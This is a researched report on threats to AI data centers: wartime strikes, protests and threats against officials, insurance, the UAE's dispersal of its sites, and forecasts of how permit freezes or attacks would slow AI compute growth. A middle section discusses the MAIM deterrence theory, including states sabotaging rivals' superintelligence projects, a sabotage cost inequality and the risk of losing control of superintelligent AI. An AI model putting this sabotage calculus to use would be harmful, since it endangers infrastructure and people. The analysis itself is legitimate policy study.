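An attacker may hit a building only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. Even then, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

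A data center that runs an army's logistics software could pass both tests, even if most of its customers are shops and banks. But the Revolutionary Guard's explanation is much too broad. Selling services to the Pentagon doesn't make each of a company's buildings a military objective, and nobody has published evidence of what was running in the ones Iran hit.

Economic damage is an even weaker justification. Most states and scholars hold that weakening an enemy's economy is not by itself a military advantage. But the US Defense Department accepts some targets that sustain a war effort, such as oil, which makes it awkward for the US to object to Iran's reasoning. The Protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian property, so Ukraine's legal case has to rest on what Yandex contributed to Russia's military.

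The civilian harm from an attack on a data center is hard to weigh because so much of it is digital. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data counts as damage to an "object". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it didn't. The harm is clearer when a hospital can't reach its records, since patients may die. As armed forces use more commercial AI, more commercial buildings will qualify as military objectives, and their protection will depend more on the rule against excessive civilian harm.

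### Arson and vandalism

Very few attacks on data centers have been recorded outside war zones. On October 18, 2026, somebody reportedly tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania. Some claimed that Russia had commissioned the attack, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Moscow. CEOBS thinks the target was more likely the site's equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. If so, the attack had little to do with data centers and did not stem from opposition to them.

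The best-known American case is a failed plot to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. The FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan, in 2021 after he tried to get explosives from an undercover agent. He hoped to disable a large part of the internet and provoke the government into a reaction that would turn Americans against it. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison. His complaint was about the government rather than land, water or electricity bills.

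There is no well-documented case of protesters seriously damaging an operating AI data center. Smaller incidents, such as cut fences or damaged diggers, have surely happened, but nobody publishes a national count of them. Police would record most as ordinary vandalism or theft, without noting what the building was for. The nearest precedent for arson over a disputed industrial site is still the 2024 fire that cut power to Tesla's German plant, which was set at a power line rather than the plant itself.

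### Threats, arrests and a shooting

Threats against people are more common. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials across the United States have faced threats as opposition has grown, and that police have arrested residents at public meetings.

The most serious incident happened in Indianapolis in April 2026. Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor who had supported a data center in his district, said that someone fired 13 shots at his home overnight and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt. The same month, police in San Francisco arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That attack appears to have been motivated by fear of AI itself, so it shouldn't be counted as a land-use dispute, though companies will worry about it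 just as much.

Grouping the arrests at meetings with the threats is misleading. In December 2025, police removed and arrested people at a council meeting about a data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin. Two months later, police in Claremore, Oklahoma, arrested a farmer who had gone over his three-minute speaking limit. Neither incident involved a weapon or a threat. If anything, an arrest like the one in Claremore is evidence of how officials treat residents.

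Violence has been rare. Adhikari's moratorium tracker lists 632 jurisdictions, so one shooting is a rate of about one in 600, and the true rate must be lower because there must be more local disputes than that. There is no similar rate for threats, because officials don't report all of them and nobody seems to have counted those that concern data centers.

Threats against local officials were already common before data centers became controversial. Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative recorded roughly 600 incidents of threats and harassment against US local officials in 2024, when few towns had a data center dispute. Some officials who now receive threats over data centers would probably have received them over schools or elections.

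### Does protest lead to violence?

Some officials and developers suggest that angry campaigns lead people to violence. The Indianapolis shooting is the best evidence for this, since the note used an opposition slogan. The heated public argument probably played some part in the shooter's choice of target, but the note does not establish who fired or whether that person had ever attended a hearing.

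Protest against data centers has grown, and local moratoriums became far more frequent in the year to June 2026. Over the same period, known attacks on American data center sites or officials went from about none to one shooting. If campaigns regularly led to violence, attacks should have risen along with them, but one event is too few to estimate a trend or to distinguish a small effect from none.

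The known attackers elsewhere don't fit the claim well either. Pendley acted out of a general hatred of the government, and no public evidence links the Tesla arson to the plant's local opponents.

An alternative explanation is that violence becomes more likely when lawful opposition fails. The Minnesota farmers who toppled power-line towers in the 1970s had first lost in the state supreme court. In Port Washington, by contrast, residents won their ballot measure on large tax incentives a few months after the arrests. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they give officials a reason to keep hearings and ballots open. They don't justify treating people who take part in those processes as suspects.

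Threats could still affect what gets built even if no one is hurt. A councillor who fears for her family may vote against a project or decline to run again. A developer may respond by hiding its identity for longer, which would probably increase opposition.

### Would states sabotage a rival's AI project?

The strikes in the Gulf and Russia were part of wars that were not about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states might also attack one another's AI projects to halt AI development. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta.

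Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that got it first might be able to disarm or dominate all others, and a state that lost control of it would also put the others in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop such a project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to begin with spying and covert interference, and to attack data centers openly if nothing milder worked. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to bid for dominance.

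"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the leading AI powers already deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage the others' projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals check what the sites are doing.

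A rough inequality helps to locate the disagreements. Let *q* be the chance that the project will succeed if left alone, *H* the harm that success would do to the rival, *e* the chance that sabotage works, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. The rival gains from sabotage when

*e* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that *H* is 100 on some scale and sabotage works half the time. When the project has a 10% chance of success, the rival should accept a loss of up to 5 to stop it. At 80%, it should accept a loss of up to 40. If the rival would lose 20 from retaliation, its threat is credible only when the project is close to succeeding. MAIM therefore depends on rivals knowing how close the project is.

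Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments could tell when a rival's AI project is dangerous enough to attack. The most important progress may be in algorithms, which satellites can't detect, so a government could miss a project until it was too late or attack a harmless one by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that AI companies leak, that spies are good at stealing from them, and that very large data centers are easy to find. The last point will weaken after 2026 if software keeps getting more efficient, because smaller sites could then do the same work.

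It is unclear how long sabotage would delay a project. Yandex removed its supercomputers within about two weeks, if its account is true, while Amazon had not restored its Gulf sites after six months. A company with several large sites would lose part of its computing capacity but keep its models, which it can easily copy. A delay might be enough for the rival, which could use the time to catch up or negotiate. But the attack could also make the victim more determined. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq secretly started a larger nuclear weapons program after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

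The comparison with nuclear weapons is probably the weakest part of the theory. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation question it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on an estimate, at something a private company is doing on its own land. An attack on a data center in Texas would be an attack on the United States, and *C* would include the risk of nuclear war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that imperfect deterrence is better than the alternatives, an unrestrained race or reliance on a treaty that nobody has signed.

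The 2026 attacks are only weak evidence about whether governments would strike data centers to stop someone from building superintelligence. They make it harder to argue that governments would be unwilling to attack commercial data centers, including ones owned by an American company or located in a nuclear-armed country. But Iran and Ukraine were already at war and had already accepted most of the consequences that are supposed to deter an attacker in peacetime. Neither was trying to prevent superintelligence, and no government is publicly known to have attacked a foreign data center for that reason.

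### The UAE changes its plans

The clearest effect on construction is in the UAE, where the state-linked company G42 is building a 5 GW AI campus near Abu Dhabi with American partners. The original plan was a single site of about ten square miles. On September 11, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the government was quietly reconsidering this plan and would probably spread most of the capacity over several places. Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) describes the result as a network of smaller, hardened sites.

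The $30 billion first phase is going ahead with changes, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report. This phase includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster whose first 200 MW were due to open this year. Officials were considering air defenses and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive data centers, such as military ones, inside mountains. G42 said work was on schedule and that it keeps the details under review.

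So up to 4 GW may move, though within the same country. Each new site will need its own land, power line and cooling plant, which will add cost and probably time, but nobody has published an estimate of either. Speakers at a June forum predicted that the big companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*), and so far the companies have stayed. Amazon also says it will replace its damaged equipment. But in October Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets again if the fighting resumed.

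If the UAE buries and scatters its data centers, they will be safer from Iran but harder for anyone to monitor. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want large data centers in remote places, where rivals can watch them. Governments that fear drone attacks this year are unlikely to leave their data centers exposed because of a theory about superintelligence.

### Insurance and security costs

Insurers were struggling with data centers before the October strikes. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured. The main reason is size, since insurers limit how much they will risk at one site, and a fire or tornado could destroy a campus just as a missile could. In *Data centers have an insurance problem*, McDonnell (2026) lists skeptical insurers as the latest problem for developers,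 after hardware shortages, opposition from neighbors and permitting delays.

War widens the gap because ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage. An owner in the Gulf has to buy separate cover, and the Council on Foreign Relations says the price has been rising. If a 1 GW campus were worth $40 billion and insurers would cover half of it, an illustrative war premium of 1% a year on the insured half would be $200 million, about what the campus would waste in nine idle days. A company with AI revenue could afford that. The uninsured $20 billion is a harder problem because somebody has to accept the risk of losing it, and lenders usually want insurance on the buildings that secure their loans.

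Owners have also tried to pass the risk on to customers. During the October strikes, Yandex changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it isn't liable. It told customers to arrange spare capacity with its competitors.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that the insurance broker Howden has found that war, natural disaster and liability risks cluster around data centers in ways that separate policies don't capture. An insurer with modest shares in ten campuses could take losses on several at once if they are in the same region. But Delpuech (2026), writing for the rating agency S&P in *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, calls these campuses the insurance industry's latest growth opportunity. Insurers will probably offer more cover at higher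 prices, at least for American sites.

Nobody has published a total of company spending on guarding data centers, so there is no way to tell whether it has jumped since March. Government action is still at the proposal stage. Russia is considering new protection for its sites. In Washington, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, 2026) urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings as well as the networks. A UN adviser said that Europe should slow down its "AI factories", the computing centers that the EU is helping to fund (Euronews, *Why are data centres becoming military targets?*, 2026). There is no sign that any of these centers has slowed down.

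## Forecasts of how far delays and attacks would change compute growth

Local votes and drone strikes seem so far to have changed where companies build AI data centers more than how much they build. A longer permit freeze or a wider war could also change the total. Estimating that change requires a forecast of what companies would build without interference, and forecasters disagree. Their figures for new US capacity in 2027 differ by more than 10 GW, about as much as a permit freeze in Texas could remove from 2028 capacity in the worst case.

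### Rival forecasts for 2026 to 2028

SemiAnalysis has one of the lowest counts of delayed projects and the highest forecast of growth. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the world to add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, about as much as it had at the end of 2024. They count 60 GW under construction. More than 24 GW of that is at 40 campuses due to open in 2027, and most of those campuses are over half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. They also cite just under $1 trillion of leases that tenants signed this year and can't cancel.

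Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028, but builders haven't started most of it, so this forecast is much less secure than the one for 2027. Opponents can therefore do little to reduce the 2027 additions, but they could possibly reduce those in 2028 a good deal.

SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, expects much slower growth. Its *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* disputes the 21 GW US figure that both SemiAnalysis and SynMax's own partner, IIR Energy, had published. SynMax treats land clearing as the first reliable sign that a project is real. Land had not been cleared for about 2 GW of the 21 GW, and several more GW would have had to be finished faster than similar projects usually are. For 2027, Business Report gives SynMax's estimate as the low 20s of GW, compared with IIR's 37 GW.

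By August 4, 2026, developers had begun clearing land for about 17 GW of IIR's 37 GW. A project that began that day and took the median 18 months would finish in February 2028. Reaching even the low 20s of gigawatts in 2027 would therefore require some projects that hadn't started by August, totaling a few gigawatts, to be built faster than the median.

SynMax may also be undercounting. It found just under 35 GW of projects with land cleared since April 2025 and treats that as the most that could open from 2025 through 2027. But crews began clearing the Abilene site in May 2024, and its last two buildings probably opened only this November. Later phases at an existing campus may need no new clearing. SynMax says it sees no evidence that it is missing projects.

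Goldman Sachs, which forecasts the power data centers use rather than the capacity that opens, expects US demand to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. The 25 GW increase in 2027 is closer to SynMax's figure than to SemiAnalysis's, though demand should lag behind capacity because new buildings take time to fill.

| Forecaster | What it forecasts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
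| SemiAnalysis | New capacity worldwide | – | Over 50 GW | – |
| SemiAnalysis | New US capacity | 21 GW | 33.8 GW in 20 states | 62.2 GW |
| IIR Energy | New US capacity | 21 GW | 37 GW | – |
| SynMax | New US capacity | 14–16 GW | Low 20s of GW | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Growth in US power demand | 10 GW | 25 GW | – |

Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thought a SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW for 2027 was too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. His guess is close to SynMax's number, but he called it a hunch, and it deserves less weight than a count of buildings.

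Forecasters also disagree about the recent past, which limits how precise their growth forecasts can be. S&P Global reports that the US grid supplied about 64.4 GW to data centers in 2025, twice Goldman's figure for the same year. S&P includes crypto-mining, which may explain some of the gap, and the two firms presumably define demand differently. Axios reports that Sightline Climate counted less than 6 GW of new capacity coming online in 2025.

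Less than four weeks remain in 2026, so the year's figures will soon test the forecasts. SynMax's method deserves more trust for 2027 if about 15 GW opened in the United States, and SemiAnalysis's does if the total was about 21 GW. The comparison may be inexact because the firms could disagree about when a half-filled building counts as open.

### The most that a Texas freeze could delay

Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2028, or about 18.7 GW. Barkin and colleagues call a prolonged freeze on the state's environmental permits the biggest risk to their forecast. Writing just before the November election, they considered a freeze lasting from September 2026 to the end of the legislative session in May 2027, a little over eight months.

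If every Texas site due in 2028 opened eight months late, and the original opening dates were spread evenly over the year, the sites due from May to December would open in 2029 instead. The delay would move eight twelfths of the state's 18.7 GW out of 2028, or about 12.4 GW. That is a fifth of the US total for the year.

Each month of delay moves another 1.56 GW, or 2.5% of the US total. The table applies this to freezes of different lengths.

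| Delay to every Texas site | What might cause it | Capacity leaving 2028 | Share of US additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A repeat of the autumn 2026 freeze | 3.1 GW | 5% |
| 4 months | A pause from the new governor's inauguration to the end of the session | 6.2 GW | 10% |
| 7 months | A pause until new laws take effect in late summer | 10.9 GW | 17.5% |
| 8 months | The freeze that SemiAnalysis considered | 12.4 GW | 20% |
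| 12 months | A pause of a full year | 18.7 GW | 30% |

The actual freeze ended after eight weeks, so an eight-month delay would now require another freeze, such as the moratorium Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised.

The 12.4 GW figure is probably far more than a freeze of that length would delay, because the calculation assumes that no site has slack in its schedule. Barkin and colleagues cite SemiAnalysis's September estimate that 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW under local restrictions, or 7.5%, would be late. If the same share applied to Texas, an eight-month freeze would push about 0.9 GW out of 2028, or 1.5% of the US total. The true share is probably higher, because SemiAnalysis counted 2.3 GW of late capacity by October, according to Tom's Hardware, and a freeze on air permits affects the backup generators that nearly every site needs.

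The calculation also assumes that Texas would otherwise meet the forecast. S&P Global projected that data center demand in Texas would grow 35.9% in 2026, to 13.5 GW, an increase of about 3.6 GW. Adding 18.7 GW in 2028 would be about five times that increase, and more than the state's data centers use today. Some of those projects will be late whether or not the governor imposes a freeze, for example because they are waiting for transformers, so the freeze would not be the cause of their delay.

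Other simplifications understate the effect of a freeze. Developers often aim to open buildings by the end of the year, and if every Texas site were due after April, an eight-month delay would move the full 18.7 GW into 2029. A freeze also leaves a backlog of applications, and the law that ends it might impose conditions that some sites can't meet.

Before the election, Barkin and colleagues counted roughly 30 GW of 2028 capacity in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause. Texas had more than 60% of that capacity. A pause in Ohio or Oregon would reduce the national total much less than one in Texas, though it could hurt a company with a large site there just as much.

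### Whether buildings or chips are scarcer

A delayed data center reduces AI compute only if chips would have been available to fill it. Suppose that US builders would otherwise finish 62.2 GW of data centers in 2028, and that the freeze would remove 12.4 GW, leaving 49.8 GW. If chip factories could supply only enough chips for 50 GW, the freeze would reduce compute by 0.2 GW. The reduction would be 5.2 GW with enough chips for 55 GW, and the full 12.4 GW with enough chips for all 62.2 GW.

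SemiAnalysis and SynMax disagree about which of these cases is closest to the truth. Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think chips may become scarcer than power. SynMax's *Placing the Bust* argues that power will stay scarce and that chips, which lose value quickly, will pile up without enough power to run them.

Each firm's view follows from its construction forecast. If builders add 50 GW in a year, chip factories may struggle to make enough chips to fill it, but if builders add half as much, chips will be left over. Under SemiAnalysis's forecast, a Texas freeze would therefore remove many gigawatts but possibly little computing capacity. If SynMax is right, the freeze would remove fewer gigawatts, but each one lost would reduce computing capacity more.

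Chips meant for a delayed building won't always be easy to install in one that is already open. Designers plan a data hall's cooling and electrical systems around a particular generation of chip. The company that bought the chips also may not control the building with spare power, in which case it would have to rent space from a competitor or wait.

### From late gigawatts to lost computing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch's evidence for this is not statistically significant, and a lull between generations of Nvidia chips could explain the apparent slowdown.

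If all the world's new computing arrived eight months late, the amount added in any quarter would fall by 46%, to 54% of what it would have been (2^(−8/9), given a nine-month doubling time). A freeze in Texas would affect only part of the supply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States. If Texas gets 30% of that, it gets about 22% of the world's new computing. Delaying that share by eight months would cut new computing worldwide by about 10% (22% of 46%), which the world would make up in about six weeks at the current growth rate.

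Six weeks is again the worst case, which assumes no slack and no way to put the chips elsewhere. The conversion is also rough because it treats Texas's share of new US buildings as its share of new US chips. The effect would fade once the delayed sites opened.

A late site can also open with better chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025 while its data center power tripled, so its computing per watt improved by about a third each year. If the owner has not yet bought the chips, a site that opens eight months late could have about 20% more computing per watt than it would have had on time.

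The gain from waiting could be larger for running AI agents. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the growth in inference capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity. A builder that has already taken delivery of its chips gains nothing from newer ones, and pays for the old ones while they sit in a warehouse.

### What losing one site would cost

Sabotage removes existing compute, so its effect is simpler to calculate. Suppose that 40 sites of equal size hold all frontier compute, or 2.5% each. Closing one site for a week would remove about 0.05% of a year's capacity, and closing it for a year would remove 2.5%. Even if every site lost a week in the same year, the total loss would be about 2%.

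Forty is a conservative estimate for the world as a whole. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it then tracked held 44% of global AI computing. The average tracked site had about 0.5%, so losing it for a week would reduce the world's capacity for the year by about 0.01%.

Real sites vary widely in size. Colossus 2, the largest, has 1,246 MW of the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI now tracks, or about 8%. If the tracked sites still hold 44% of the world's AI computing, Colossus 2 has about 3.5% of it. Losing the site would be serious for SpaceXAI, but Epoch estimates that the world's AI computing tripled in 2025, and growth at that rate would replace 3.5% in under two weeks.

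The Texas freeze and an attack can be compared by multiplying the capacity affected by the time it is unavailable. In the worst case, the freeze would delay 18.7 GW by eight months, a loss of about 150 GW-months. Closing Colossus 2 for a year would lose 15 GW-months, so an attacker would have to close ten sites that large for a year to match that. If the freeze delayed only 7.5% of the Texas capacity, the loss would be about 11 GW-months, less than from closing Colossus 2 for a year.

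### When the averages mislead

These averages are for attacks on one site at a time, but attackers in a war hit several. Yandex lost three of its six main sites in four days, and Amazon still hadn't restored its Gulf sites after six months. Losing three of the 40 equal sites for six months would remove 3.75% of a year's capacity. If all three belonged to one company or were in one country, that company or country would lose a many times larger share of its own capacity.

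The damage would also differ between labs. OpenAI is the only leading lab to have disclosed the total power capacity of its compute over several years. According to Epoch AI, its fleet grew from about 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. If the fleet tripled again, it would reach 5.7 GW at the end of 2026. Losing one planned 1 GW site would reduce that by 18%, to 4.7 GW, and put OpenAI about two months behind its trend. The same gigawatt would be a very small share of the world's compute supply.

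A lab that lost capacity to a delay or attack could rent from cloud companies, though the price would be high if it needed hundreds of megawatts at once. Renting is possible because the leading labs use only a minority of the world's AI computing. The share they don't use may shrink, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry as a whole in 2025.

When a lab loses a site that is training a leading model, the site's share of total computing is a poor measure of the harm. Suppose a lab plans to train a model for three months at its largest site, and an attack closes the site after two. The work survives in saved copies, but training can't resume until the lab frees enough chips elsewhere, and it may have to take them away from paying users. A rival that is a few months behind could catch up during the delay.

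The largest site's share of the world's AI compute is holding steady or rising, so it is not becoming a less important target. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year, which is at least as fast as the world's stock grew in 2025. The locations of a lab's training sites are a better guide to how an attack could slow that lab than any global average.

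### Paying to stay

Companies have several ways around a blocked site, and the simplest is to meet the objectors' terms. According to Barkin and colleagues, most conditions that politicians propose short of a pause raise a project's cost without preventing its approval. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change the cooling or sign a community agreement, and then build.

Some companies pay for local infrastructure long before they need a vote. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, which it leases to the city for $10 a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that experienced operators secure permits partly through spending like this, along with local lawyers and long relationships with utility executives. Other companies provide power infrastructure. Oracle is supplying DTE, a Michigan utility, with batteries to support its load, and Meta is paying for the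 power plant that Entergy will build to serve it.

Paying adds the fewest new risks, but it doesn't work during a statewide freeze, when no official can approve even a generous offer. Factory-built modules can then recover some of the lost time, because workers can assemble them while the permit is pending and fewer skilled workers are needed at the site. But the Nebius project in New Jersey used prefabrication heavily and still took more than twice as long as its developer had planned.

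### Moving within the United States

Companies usually need to plan a move to another state in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a project can take more than four years from buying the land to opening, so a developer that lost a Texas site in early 2027 and then started looking for farmland elsewhere might not open until 2031. Large companies therefore hold land in several places. They also often withdraw a proposal before a vote so that other counties can't cite a public defeat. Some firms now sell or lease land that already has a grid connection, which costs more but can save years, because the wait for a new connection has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

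A project that relocates may end up on a weaker grid. Goldman Sachs expects data center growth to raise reliability risks in the mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest, but to have a relatively small effect in Texas and Georgia, which plan more new generation. A project that leaves Texas because of a permit freeze could move to a region where power is harder to get and household bills are already the main complaint. Relocation also adds large sites to the states that still welcome them, and voters there may change their minds.

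### On-site power

Developers who generate power on site avoid the wait for the grid, but they need turbines, a gas supply and an air permit. Buyers commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue for equipment. If a 1 GW plant cost $2 billion, a developer would pay $200 million to $300 million before knowing whether regulators would let the plant run.

New Mexico blocked the pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant planned at the Stargate campus there. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant that would power computing for Microsoft. Seven of the nine delivery stages in the companies' $17.4 billion contract, signed in September 2025, depend on that plant. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* warns that on-site capacity could be as low as 5 GW by the end of 2027 if many projects have delays like these.

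A site with no grid connection also depends on a single gas supply and on one state agency's view of its permit.

### Building abroad

Other countries could absorb only part of the data center capacity rejected in the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that 38 GW is expected online in 2027, apparently in the United States alone. If the world adds a little over 50 GW, as SemiAnalysis expects, other countries together would add roughly 12 GW. Moving the 12.4 GW from the Texas worst case abroad would require those countries to roughly double their construction.

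Individual projects can move more easily. Epoch AI expected one campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, to grow from the equivalent of about 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026 to about 490,000 in October. It projects that a campus in Sines, Portugal, will grow from about 32,000 to 470,000 between April 2026 and September 2027. For comparison, it put Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million in July.

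Companies that build abroad won't necessarily face less opposition. Korolov notes that many jurisdictions worldwide already have moratoriums on data centers. Gulf governments have been the most welcoming, offering cheap energy and state money, and Epoch projected that Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100 equivalents by 2028. But the UAE is within range of Iranian drones, and it now plans to spread out and harden its sites.

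A company that leaves a hostile county in Indiana for Abu Dhabi trades a risk of months of delay for a small risk of losing the site altogether. If the move avoids an eight-month delay to 1 GW, it saves 8 GW-months. If a strike would put the site out of use for two years, a loss of 24 GW-months, the move increases expected compute only if the chance of such a strike is below one in three. That threshold is high enough that the move looks good on compute alone, but the calculation leaves out the danger to workers in the building, the price of war insurance and the uninsured loss of tens of billions of dollars in equipment.

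### Splitting a training run

A lab can also train one model across several smaller sites instead of one enormous one. Communication between the sites can slow training, because chips that train a model together have to keep combining the updates each one computes. If a model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each update takes two bytes per parameter, one exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link carrying 10 terabits a second. If the sites exchange updates at every training step and a step takes a few seconds, the chips could spend much of their time waiting.

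To train a model across several data centers, labs can buy faster links or exchange updates less often. Google reported training its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers in 2023, and Microsoft says it has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated network. *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, tested a method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The resulting models performed as well as conventionally trained ones, and the chips exchanged 500 times less data. But the models were tiny by today's standards, and labs publish little about how well such methods work for frontier models.

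Splitting a project across several sites changes the range of likely outcomes more than the average. Suppose a 1 GW site has an 80% chance of opening on time. Four 250 MW sites, each with the same independent chance, would also deliver an average of 0.8 GW on time. But the chance that at least three of the four open on time would be 82%, and the chance that none does would be below 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 5 for the single site. Smaller sites may also attract less opposition, as smaller wind farms did.

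The sites' independence matters because one permit freeze would stop four sites in Texas, and four in the Gulf could all come under attack in the same week. Spreading them across states and countries means dealing with four sets of approvals, grid connections and neighbors, and relying on long fiber links that someone could cut. Each site also has to hold a copy of the model during training, so splitting a run gives thieves more places to steal it from.
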